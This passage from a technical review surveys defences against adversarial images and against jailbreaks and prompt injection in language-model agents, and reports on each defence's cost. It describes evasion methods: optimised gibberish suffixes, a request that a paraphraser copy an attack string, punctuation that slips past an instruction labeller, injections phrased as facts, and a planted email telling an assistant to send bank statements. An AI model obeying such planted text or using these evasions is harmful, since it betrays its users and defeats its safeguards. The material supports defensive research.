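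Most of that movement comes from the noise, and it is nearly the same for every version of the image. If the noise stays fixed, purification pulls neighbouring images together. A cloud of slightly altered copies with a radius of 1.0 shrank to 0.24. Liu and Wei call this compression and measure it as

‖*f*(*x* + η) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖η‖,

where *f* is the purifier with fixed noise and η is a small random change. A smaller ratio means that less of the change reaches the classifier, so it is less likely to push the image across the boundary between two classes.

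| Noise steps | Share of a small random change that remains | Accuracy under attack with known noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

A designer can estimate the ratio without running an attack, so it's a quick way to compare purifiers. It doesn't replace testing with an attack, because attackers look for the changes that purification shrinks least, and purification leaves natural-looking changes largely intact.

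Flow-based purifiers replace the noising and denoising with a learned path. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, pair each attacked image *x*₀ with its clean original *x*₁ and train a network on points along the straight line between them:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) × *x*₀ + *t* × *x*₁.

At each point the network learns to predict the direction *x*₁ − *x*₀. To purify a new image, the system follows the predicted directions in small steps. Against attackers who don't know about the purifier, this version lost no accuracy on clean images. But it must be trained on examples of attacks, and a path without randomness is easier for someone who knows it to attack. Collaert and colleagues therefore built another version that adds noise. It did better than earlier purifiers against Wang and colleagues' attack, though all of them lost much of their accuracy.

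Some compression methods replace discarded detail, such as the texture of leaves, with plausible substitutes. Räber and colleagues compared more and less realistic versions of these methods on ImageNet. Against attacks of size 4/255, greater realism raised a classifier's accuracy from 16% to 35% with one method and from 27% to 39% with another, compared with 5% for JPEG. These compressors use no randomness, so hidden noise can't explain the gain. Räber and colleagues argue that obscured gradients don't explain it either, having also tested attacks that replaced the compressor's gradients with those of a simpler network trained to imitate it. However, their attacks took only ten steps by default, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, so accuracy may be lower under a longer attack.

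### What ordinary images lose

Random purification makes the classifier inconsistent even when nobody attacks it. In Wang and colleagues' tests with DiffPure, the classifier correctly labeled 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images in an average run, but for 23% of the images, at least one of ten runs gave a wrong label.

Tests also miss some of the damage, because the usual test images closely resemble the diffusion model's training images. A classifier typically trains on recoloured and rotated pictures and learns to ignore such differences. A diffusion model usually isn't trained on them, because its makers want natural-looking output, so it may "correct" an unusual colour in a way that changes the label. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compared DiffPure with a purifier trained to turn attacked images directly into clean ones. On a scale of structural similarity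 where 1 means identical, purified ImageNet pictures scored 0.73 with DiffPure and 0.93 with the direct purifier. They considered only attackers who don't adapt. The direct purifier learns from the same kind of comparison as DISCO, which Lee and Kim reduced to 0%, so it needs a stronger test before anyone relies on it.

Purification damages small text most. Lin and colleagues purified photographs containing text before Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about them. Most diffusion models work at a fixed size, and shrinking each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered accuracy by about 11 points in a single run, and by 4 points when the system took the most common answer from 20 runs. Each run took 1.4 seconds, so 20 runs added about 28 seconds per photograph.

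On pages from a simulated web shop, where the model had to pick one of five products, the same full-resolution purifier lowered accuracy on clean pages by only 3 points. On 60 attacked pages, accuracy was 85% with the purifier and 40% with the best simple repair that lowered clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. The attackers could change colour values by up to 64/255 and knew the model, but they didn't know about the purifier. Lin and colleagues list resistance to attackers who know about the purifier as a separate requirement.

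### Purification or adversarial training

Lee and Kim tested both approaches on ImageNet with the same attack limit (4/255) and type of classifier. They also tested their own purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, using less noise in the early rounds. Nguyen and colleagues later timed the two purifiers on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor.

| Defence | Clean images right | Attacked images right | Purification time per image |
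|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three adversarially trained classifiers | 63.9% | 39.1% | None |
| DiffPure | 71.5% | 38.7% | 4.1 seconds |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.7% | 42.2% | 47 seconds |

On these figures, DiffPure leads by nearly 8 points in accuracy on ordinary images but has no advantage in protection. Purifying a million images would take it about 1,150 hours on one such processor, while Lee and Kim's purifier would take 13,000. An adversarially trained classifier needs only its usual single run per image, although it needs extra training beforehand.

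The purifiers' protection is probably overstated too. On an easier set of ten ImageNet classes with the same limit, Wang and colleagues' attack left DiffPure with 38% accuracy, versus 54% under the ordinary averaged attack. If the full ImageNet figure fell by the same 16 points and one image in 10,000 were an attack, adversarial training would be better only if a successful attack did at least roughly 5,000 times as much harm as a wrong label for an honest user. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Lee and Kim measured accuracy under attack of 66% for adversarial training, 56% for their own purifier and 47% for DiffPure.

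Newer purifiers are faster. Nguyen and colleagues use more noise than DiffPure but correct the result to keep it near the input, and their method takes only 1.1 seconds per image. They report 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much too weak for testing randomized purifiers. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 64% under AutoAttack but 47% under their averaged attack. It is therefore unclear whether the faster purifier also protects better.

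Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier can make it less accurate under attack. Lee and Kim found that purification lowered one such classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69% to 58%, and to 53% with more noise. They used stronger attacks than Nie and colleagues, who had reported that the combination had the strengths of both defenses. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure reduced another classifier's accuracy from 60% to an average of about 52% over ten runs, and that only 35% of images were classified correctly in every run.

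## Repairing prompts and documents

A defender can change text much more than an image, because completely different wording can have the same meaning. But rewording also preserves any harmful meaning in the text.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

In 2023 Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the protected model received it. The attacks were harmful requests followed by 20 tokens of optimised gibberish. The table shows how often three small models of the time complied.

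| Model | Request with gibberish | Same prompt, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

ChatGPT usually dropped the gibberish and kept the request. For example, a prompt asking for a plan to hack into a secure network became a fluent request for a strategy to breach one. Vicuna refuses most such requests, so paraphrasing brought its compliance back down to 5%. Alpaca complies with nearly all of them, so removing the gibberish hardly mattered. Alpaca gained a little protection only because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

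Paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered response quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of this loss probably came from ChatGPT occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it, so that the protected model received the answer as its prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend paraphrasing only prompts that a detector flags. Their perplexity filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, so a 10% loss on those would lower average quality by only about 0.6%.

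Retokenisation is a milder repair that keeps every letter. The word "studying" can be one token or two, "study" and "ing". Retokenisation randomly breaks tokens into smaller ones to disrupt attack strings that depend on exact combinations of tokens. At the best setting, attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but it did not fall on Falcon. Vicuna's responses beat a reference model's 48% of the time, down from 54%. Vicuna also complied with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%, perhaps because it had learned to refuse only text split in the usual way.

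Jain and colleagues also attacked a paraphraser built on Llama 2. With full access to it, they found a prompt that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who could not inspect the paraphraser.

### A safety rule about one word

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) replaced the vague idea of a harmful answer with an exact rule that an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". They trained three models to avoid the word and tested several defences that act on the prompt. When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts, the models avoided the word at least 99.6% of the time, even if the prompts included optimised attack strings.

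Kim and colleagues then added a plain English request asking the paraphraser to copy the attack string unchanged. The string got through, and the models avoided the word on only 10%, 38% and 18% of prompts. A perplexity filter did no better once the attackers put enough ordinary prose before the string to lower the average perplexity. The attackers needed the models' weights to optimise the string, but they only needed to know about the paraphraser to get the string past it.

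Both defences target odd wording, which only some attacks use, rather than the harm itself. A filter that searched each answer for "purple" would have stopped every attack, but only because the rule is exact. Real definitions of harm are much less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier from a jailbreak benchmark to filter answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64% of one model's answers.

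### Rewriting what an agent reads

Planted instructions seldom rely on gibberish. An instruction to forward a report works through its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase would work just as well. Rewriters for agents therefore have to change both the meaning and the wording of anything that looks like an instruction. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, includes a paraphraser prompted to turn text into neutral facts and remove any commands.

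The rewriter is a language model too, so it may obey the planted instruction. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, tested paraphrasing on short texts with planted instructions. In 82.7% of cases the paraphraser carried out the planted task itself, so the instruction never reached the protected model and the defence appeared to work. A paraphraser that obeys planted instructions may be acceptable if it has no tools that could do damage.

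A defence called SIC checks whether its rewriter has removed the instructions from a text. According to *No More, No Less* (2026), the system adds a harmless instruction of its own to each text before rewriting it. If that instruction is still there afterwards, or if a second model finds instructions in the rewritten text, the agent halts. SIC thus repairs inputs but falls back on rejection, so its users still face false alarms that stop their work.

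### Deleting every instruction to the AI

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes text instead of rewriting it. It follows the computer security principle that data should not contain executable instructions. The system removes every instruction addressed to an AI from tool outputs, which are whatever an agent gets back when it opens an email, runs a search or queries a database. Because it removes harmless instructions too, it does not have to judge whether an instruction is malicious, which can depend on what the user asked for.

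A small model labels each word by whether it belongs to an instruction to an AI, much as grammar software labels nouns and verbs. The system deletes the words labelled as instructions and gives the rest to the agent. Suppose an email contains requests for John to post his application and pay a fee, followed by an instruction for his email assistant to send his bank statements to a stranger. The system should delete only the instruction to the assistant.

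To train the labeller, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the instructions to an AI in 4,000 texts from two public collections, one covering tool use and the other ordinary instructions with responses. None of the texts was an attack, so the team did not need to collect realistic attacks. They checked 100 samples from each labelling run by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% on average. An extended version of the labeller also trains on about 5,400 artificial tool outputs containing instructions from known attacks, with random characters and formatting tags inserted during training.

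GPT-4 could have done the labelling in live use too, but instructions in the text can stop it from labelling correctly. In an example from Das and colleagues, an email contained an instruction to skip certain passages, and GPT-4 returned the email with the planted instruction unmarked. Their own labeller has 279 million parameters and produces only labels, so it cannot follow instructions. An attacker can still look for wording that it labels wrongly.

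### Cleaning compared with blocking

Das and colleagues compared their cleaner with a detector that stops the agent whenever it flags a tool output. They tested both on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. The following results use GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
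|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 47% | 35% |
| Blocking detector | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Cleaner trained to find attacks | 79% | 54% | 22% |
| CommandSans, extended version | 77% | 64% | 3% |

With the blocking detector, the agent finished only 7 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The perfect security score is therefore weak evidence that the detector can recognize attacks, because an agent that has stopped cannot be hijacked. If each task involved five tool outputs, a false alarm rate of 37% per output would stop about nine in ten tasks.

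This result covers one detector on one benchmark. The same detector did much less damage on Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, where it lowered GPT-4o's completion rate without attacks from 73% to 62% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 93% to 90%. Tuning the threshold to AgentDojo's documents might also have reduced the damage on that benchmark. Three of the four authors work for Snyk, a security company, and Das did the work as an intern there.

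The cleaner's apparent gain without attacks, from 69% to 77%, amounts to eight tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed four fewer tasks with the cleaner, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed five fewer. Differences this small could be mostly chance, so cleaning probably reduces the number of AgentDojo tasks completed by a few in a hundred at most. The averages hide a larger loss on attacked travel tasks, where GPT-4o completed 64% without a defence and 46% with the cleaner. The attack success rate was 11% in both cases.

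The cleaner in the third row also labels individual words, but it learned to find malicious text rather than any instruction to an AI. It let through six times as many attacks as CommandSans. Looking for any instruction seems to work better on unfamiliar attacks, although the two cleaners were also trained on different texts. Adding attack examples to CommandSans's training data had mixed results. On BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables, news and code, the original version cut attack success from 57% to 14%, but the version with added attacks cut it only to 27%.

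### Human attackers

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack the original version. Each attacker could plant one email in the inbox of an agent that could read, search and send mail. They had the source code but not the labeller's weights, and after each attempt they could see which words the cleaner had deleted. About 2.8% of their submissions succeeded, compared with 34% without any defence.

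The attackers found two ways past the defence. One was to put punctuation inside key words, which the agent could still read but the labeller missed. The other was to present the request as an official notice about a pending task, but this succeeded only once in 360 submissions. The extended version was trained with random characters to counter the first method. This training cut the success rate to 1.7%, but the attackers had not designed their emails to beat the extended version.

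Attackers can also send more than one email. If each email had an independent 2.8% chance of succeeding, at least one of 25 would succeed about half the time. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a real attacker would not normally see what the cleaner deleted.

### Deleting by attention or by sentence

While Das and colleagues chose a labeller that cannot follow instructions, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, deliberately use a model that will. They tell Llama-3.1-8B to do whatever the document says, let it produce one token, and measure which words influenced that token most. A language model gives every earlier token a set of attention weights, which affect how much that token contributes to the next one. The score for token *k* is

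*s*ₖ = max over layers *l* of (1/*H*) × Σ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*),

where *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) is the weight that attention head *h* in layer *l* gives the token, and the sum runs over the *H* heads in that layer. The system smooths the scores, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the group with the highest score if it exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the process, up to five times, in case the document contains several planted instructions.

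This makes the system hard to evade, because an instruction strong enough to control the agent should also attract attention in the test. On six collections of long documents, no more than 4% of attacks succeeded. Clean documents lost less than one token on average. In attacked documents, the system removed about 90% of the planted tokens, and about a fifth of what it deleted was legitimate. Geng and colleagues also tried to evade their own system by repeating the instruction, padding it with filler and optimising it to attract less attention, but again no more than 4% of attacks succeeded.

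Datta and colleagues delete whole sentences with a system called SONAR. It uses a model trained to estimate the probability that one sentence implies another, *p*ₑ, or contradicts it, *p*꜀. SONAR compares the user's request with each sentence in the document and computes

alignment = *p*ₑ − *p*꜀.

A request for a summary neither implies nor contradicts a sales figure, so the sentence containing the figure scores near zero. An order to abandon the summary should score far lower. SONAR starts with sentences that stand out from the rest of the document or read like commands, then deletes them along with closely connected neighbours. On the BIPIA benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate from 32.5% to 2% for emails and from 83% to 15% for code.

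If no sentence stands out, SONAR deletes the most suspicious one anyway, unless that would leave the document empty. Across five models, this lowered a score for staying on task by about 4 points on clean documents. The real loss may be larger. The clean documents averaged only 2.2 sentences, and the score excludes factual correctness by design, so it could miss the loss of a date or a price. SONAR also sometimes deletes too much from code, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences.

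An attack on SONAR can fail and still make the agent worse at the user's task. Datta and colleagues tested attacks that mixed fragments of a command with sentences agreeing with the user's request. At most 1% succeeded, but the score for staying on task fell from between 0.82 and 0.89, depending on the type of attack, to below 0.7. They attribute the drop to the clutter that the attack adds to the document. Such a drop would suit an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent's work.

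### Instructions the user wants followed

PISanitizer cannot distinguish legitimate instructions from planted ones. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 affected cases and found that 11 involved instructions that the agent needed. One case involved a bill with instructions to pay by bank transfer and an account number, which an agent would need to pay the bill for its user.

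CommandSans is designed to delete instructions written for an AI and keep those addressed to a person. But an attacker can send a fake bill addressed to a person, and an agent told to pay the bills may pay it. A user may also want the agent to follow some instructions written for an AI, such as a colleague's notes on how an assistant should format a report.

The tasks that fail because of a defense matter most when attacks are rare. With PISanitizer, the agent failed 11 more tasks in every 100 when there was no attack, and attack success fell from 48% to 3%. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, PISanitizer is worth using only if a hijacked agent does at least about 2,400 times as much harm as a failed task. The figure is about 18,000 for the blocking detector that Das and colleagues tested. The two teams' undefended agents performed differently, so the comparison is rough.

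Geng and colleagues suggest using their system to find instructions and then asking the user to approve sensitive actions such as payments. The user would see the account number before any money moved, and could approve a legitimate bill in a moment instead of having the task fail.

### Attacks phrased as facts

An attacker can also avoid giving instructions. Geng and colleagues describe a document that calls a malicious software package the best one for a job. A user who asks which package to use may then be told to use it, and PISanitizer, which deletes instructions, has nothing to remove. CommandSans had a related problem with BIPIA's questions about code. It removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them, and attack success stayed at about 35%.

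Agents relying on their own caution can also miss attacks phrased as statements rather than instructions. *ClawSafety* (2026) compares three attacks on an agent that differed only in their phrasing. Two told the agent to update a record, and it recognised both as suspicious. The third stated that a record did not match the live system, and it succeeded without raising suspicion. Three cases are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the official notice that got past CommandSans.

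Some cleaners therefore remove certain claims as well as commands. The one in *SPILLWAY* (2026) replaces statements that a payee's account has changed. The one in *VIGIL* (2026) works on the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do. It removes commands, recommendations and warnings, along with claims that something is locked or unavailable.

Suspicious claims in a document can be true, since suppliers do sometimes change banks and some files really are locked. Deleting a true claim about new bank details may cause the agent to pay into a closed account, though keeping a false one may help a thief. True and false claims can have identical wording, so someone has to check the claim against another source, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

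## Comparing responses to altered images

A system can check a photograph by altering it in several ways and comparing the classifier's answers. This is useful because a photograph rarely comes with a second source to check it against. A picture of a dog should still look like a dog after slight blurring, but the blurring may disable an attacker's change that depends on exact pixel values. If the answers differ, the system can raise an alarm or continue with the answer that gets the most votes.

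### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built an alarm of this kind. Their system simplifies the image, for example by using fewer colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and classifies both versions. If *g*(*x*) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives the classes, then

score = Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(simplified *x*)|,

where the sum runs over all the classes. The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different class each time. The system makes two or three simplified copies, takes the highest score, and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded it.

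In tests against a fixed set of attacks, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, with 4% false alarms. It caught 85% on CIFAR-10 with 5% false alarms, and 86% on ImageNet with 8%. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, the ImageNet detector would raise about 970 false alarms for each attack it caught. These detection rates are averages that depend on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of successful attacks made with the oldest and simplest method in the test, which changes the image more than newer methods do.

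The threshold was 0.0029 for digits but 1.21 for ImageNet, because simplifying an ordinary photograph often changes the classifier's probabilities a lot. The probabilities for an attacker's photograph can therefore also change a lot without exceeding the threshold.

An attacker who knows about the alarm needs an image that the classifier gets wrong both before and after simplification, with similar probabilities. Warren He and colleagues searched for such images by adding the score to the quantity that their attack minimises. When Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their digit detector, it succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on the changes, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1% seems to come from trimming changes that the attack had found without a limit, so an attack designed for the limit would probably do better. *Bypassing Feature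 Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger attack settings got past the detector with very little visible distortion.

Xu and colleagues also varied the simplification at random, which cut the success rate of the unlimited attack from 68% to 17%. The rate rose to about 47% when the attacker prepared for three versions of the simplification at once.

### Voting over noisy copies

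Defences supported only by test results have a poor record. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A certificate would end this cycle of publishing and breaking defences for attacks within a stated limit, because it proves that no such attack can change the result.

Randomised smoothing provides one. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the share of noisy copies that get the leading label, and *p*₂ the share that get the runner-up. No change shorter than

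*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the winner. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that a share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 84% becomes about 1.

If σ is 0.5, and 80% of the copies get the label "dog" and 10% get "cat", then *R* = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. In practice the software estimates only the leading label's share and counts all the other votes as going to a single other label, so *p*₂ = 0.2 and the certified radius falls to 0.42.

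The proof works because the attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with the noise, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, and the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, every picture that the classifier would label differently lies on the side towards which the attacker pushes. A change of length *d* then reduces the leading share from *p*₁ to

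Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. In the example, 80% falls to 50% when *d* reaches 0.42. The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

These radii are small. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can alter 1,000 colour values by 8 steps out of 255 each. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values. The attackers in the purifier tests could change all of them by 4 steps, which gives a length of about 6.1. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. The table shows the results on ImageNet.

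| Noise (σ) | Clean images right | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Certifying one image took 100,000 runs of the classifier and 110 seconds. So many runs are needed because a finite sample can never show that the leading share is exactly 100%. At 99.9% confidence, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the certified radius is only about 1.5 × σ with 100 copies and a little under 4 × σ with 100,000.

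Answering without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, the system took 0.15 seconds and got 65% of images right at the lowest noise level. It gave no answer when the vote was too close to call, which was the case for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this by altering an image, just within the certified radius, so that the vote is nearly tied. The right label would still win with enough copies, but the system keeps giving no answer, so a method built to tolerate attacks rejects the input instead.

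An operator can compute the radius for an image that an attacker may already have altered. If the radius is 0.42 and the attacker changed the image by less than that, the vote on the original would have had the same winner. The attacker therefore didn't change the label, though the label may still be wrong.

Recent work mostly tries to reduce the computation required. *RRISE* (2026) puts standard certification of 50,000 ImageNet pictures at over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time, and instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a simplified, linear version of the classifier. It reports certifying more images, nearly ten times faster. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses better statistics to get larger radii from 10,000 copies without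 extra computation. With the same number of copies, the model in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) takes 53 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 80 for standard smoothing. A minute per picture is acceptable for testing a system before release but too slow for most live uses. Someone considering one of the shortcuts should check what its guarantee covers, since predicting vote shares, unlike counting them, can introduce errors on unusual images.

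### Hiding a sticker

A sticker on a road sign completely changes a few pixels. The resulting change to the image is usually far larger than any radius that smoothing can certify, but it covers only a small area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore hides parts of the image instead of adding noise.

They assume that the attacker controls one square of at most a known size, anywhere in the picture. For a sticker covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, the square is 32 pixels wide and the picture 224. The defence uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid, each 64 pixels wide, which overlap enough that at least one of them hides the whole sticker wherever it is. The system then works as follows:

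1. Classify the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, take each copy that disagrees with the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match that copy's own label, return it.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a sticker on a picture of a dog makes the classifier label it "cat", but the classifier labels the clean picture "dog" under any one mask or any pair of masks. The first-round copy whose mask hides the sticker is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so its label is "dog". If all 36 first-round copies get the same label, that label must therefore be "dog".

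If the first-round labels disagree, the second round identifies the wrong ones. When a copy labelled "cat" still shows the sticker, one of the second masks will hide it and change the label to "dog", so the copy fails the test. When the first mask already hides the sticker, the label stays "dog" under every second mask, so the copy passes. The third step can't return "cat" either. If "cat" were the majority label, the copy with the hidden sticker would have been in the minority and passed the test, so the system would already have returned "dog".

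The certificate holds only if the sticker is no larger than assumed and the classifier is right for all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. Developers need the clean image and its correct label to check the second condition, so they can measure how often the guarantee holds on a test set but can't certify a particular picture from the street.

On ImageNet, when defending against a sticker covering 2% of the image, the system classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the classifier alone. It certified 62.1% of images, while the best earlier method certified 26%. Each image took about 0.67 seconds. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds and lowered the certified share to 44%, but accuracy on clean images was still 83%. An attacker can slow the system down because any sticker that causes disagreement triggers the second round.

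Weaker assumptions about the sticker also reduce the certified share. On 500 test images, the share was 68% for a square covering 1% of the picture, but 50% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area. It was 46% for two separate 1% squares, compared with 63% for a single 2% square. Overestimating the sticker's size lowers certified accuracy somewhat, but the guarantee no longer holds if the sticker is larger than assumed.

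The method works worst when the important detail is small. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German traffic signs with a sticker covering 2.4% of the image. With two normally trained classifiers, it certified 1.7% and 4.8% of signs. A single mask can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the smaller classifier, the method certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

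Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs hidden by pairs of the same masks, which raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60%. This training lowered the larger classifier's accuracy on clean signs, with the defence in place, from 96.1% to 93.7%. When they attacked the signs with stickers designed for the undefended classifier, the defence with normal training classified 74.6% correctly, slightly less than the 76.6% with no defence. With the new training, it classified 85.7% correctly. All the stickers were digital. A classifier that can recognise a sign with its centre hidden must rely on the edges or on what remains of the symbol, and those cues may be less dependable on a real road than in the test set.

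### An alarm or a recovered answer

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) uses the same masks to warn the user of a possible attack. It classifies the whole picture and a set of partly hidden versions, and gives the warning if any answer differs. If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under each mask on its own, any sticker that changes the answer must trigger the warning, because the version that hides the sticker still gets the right label. This guarantee doesn't require correct answers under pairs of masks, so more images qualify for it.

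In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested several alarms of this type, and one called ViP did best. The table compares results on ImageNet with a sticker covering 2% of the image. For the alarms, "certified" means that any sticker that changes the answer triggers a warning.

| System | Clean images right | Right with no alarm | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (recovers the answer) | 83.9% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
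| PatchCensor (alarm) | 81.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| ViP (alarm) | 82.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The last two columns are identical for the alarms because an image is certified exactly when it raises no alarm. The published accuracy on clean images does not count false alarms. PatchCensor flags at least 14.7% of clean images, all of which it had classified correctly, and ViP flags at least 8.8%. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also notes that certified alarms often have to use a fallback.

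The alarm loses most of its advantage when false alarms count as errors. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with an older alarm, Minority Reports, using the same masks. The alarm certified up to 74.3% of images, but only about 60% when its accuracy on clean images was around 84%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser's. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover stickers, but this comparison suggests that detecting them is only slightly easier than recovering the correct answer.

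If one image in 10,000 carries a sticker, ViP is the better choice on the guaranteed figures only when a successful attack does at least about 8,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. A ratio that high may be realistic if a person can glance at each flagged image. The comparison is rough because the two systems use differently trained networks.

An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose, which Xiang and colleagues point out is a problem for a driverless car. Huang and colleagues consider driver assistance, where the system can hand over to a person. They argue that a warning is more sensible than a guess when the system can't give a reliable answer, such as when a sticker covers the digits of a speed limit sign.

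CrossCert, Zhou and colleagues' system, combines the two approaches. It runs two recovery methods, returns the first one's answer, and warns if the two disagree or if the first falls back on its majority label. On ImageNet, with a sticker covering 2% of the image, it guaranteed a warning if the answer changed for 63.2% of images, and it guaranteed the right answer for 57.8%. It guaranteed the right answer with no warning for only 39.5%, so an attacker may be able to trigger a warning on many images even where the answer is guaranteed to be right.

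Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that their system can recover the correct label with one round of masking. They give a certified share of 75.5% on ImageNet against a sticker covering 2% of the image, and 84.5% accuracy on clean images. Their masks hide every possible sticker position a fixed number of times, six in the main tests. When the labels disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times. But if an attacker got exactly six of the copies that don't hide the sticker labeled "cat", the rule would have two candidates. The paper's theorems prove that the masks hide the sticker, which doesn't rule this out. The certified share is also close to the 74% that alarms reach by checking single masks, which would make sense if the proof shows only that the method can detect the sticker. By the paper's formula, these settings need 1,176 masked copies per image,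 while PatchCleanser uses at most 666. A buyer should treat the 75.5% as unproven until someone has tried to exploit the rule.

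## Comparing responses to altered prompts

A defence that alters an image several times can take a vote by counting the labels the model assigns to the copies. Two chatbot answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so a defence that compares them must first define agreement. The simplest option is to check only whether the model refused.

### Voting over scrambled copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) copies the prompt several times and changes a random 5% or 10% of the characters in each copy. The model responds to every copy, and a checker labels each response as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other responses. In the tests with optimised gibberish strings, the checker only searched for stock refusal phrases such as apologies, so "jailbreak" meant only that the model had answered.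 A harmless question gets an answer on most copies, and the user receives one of those answers.

Let α be the chance that altering a copy breaks the attack. With *N* copies, the defence succeeds if at least half of them are broken, which has probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies, five broken ones are enough. If α is 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time, but if α is 0.1, it succeeds only 0.2% of the time. Answering a single altered copy would have succeeded 80% and 10% of the time. Voting therefore helps when alterations usually break the attack, and makes things worse when they usually don't.

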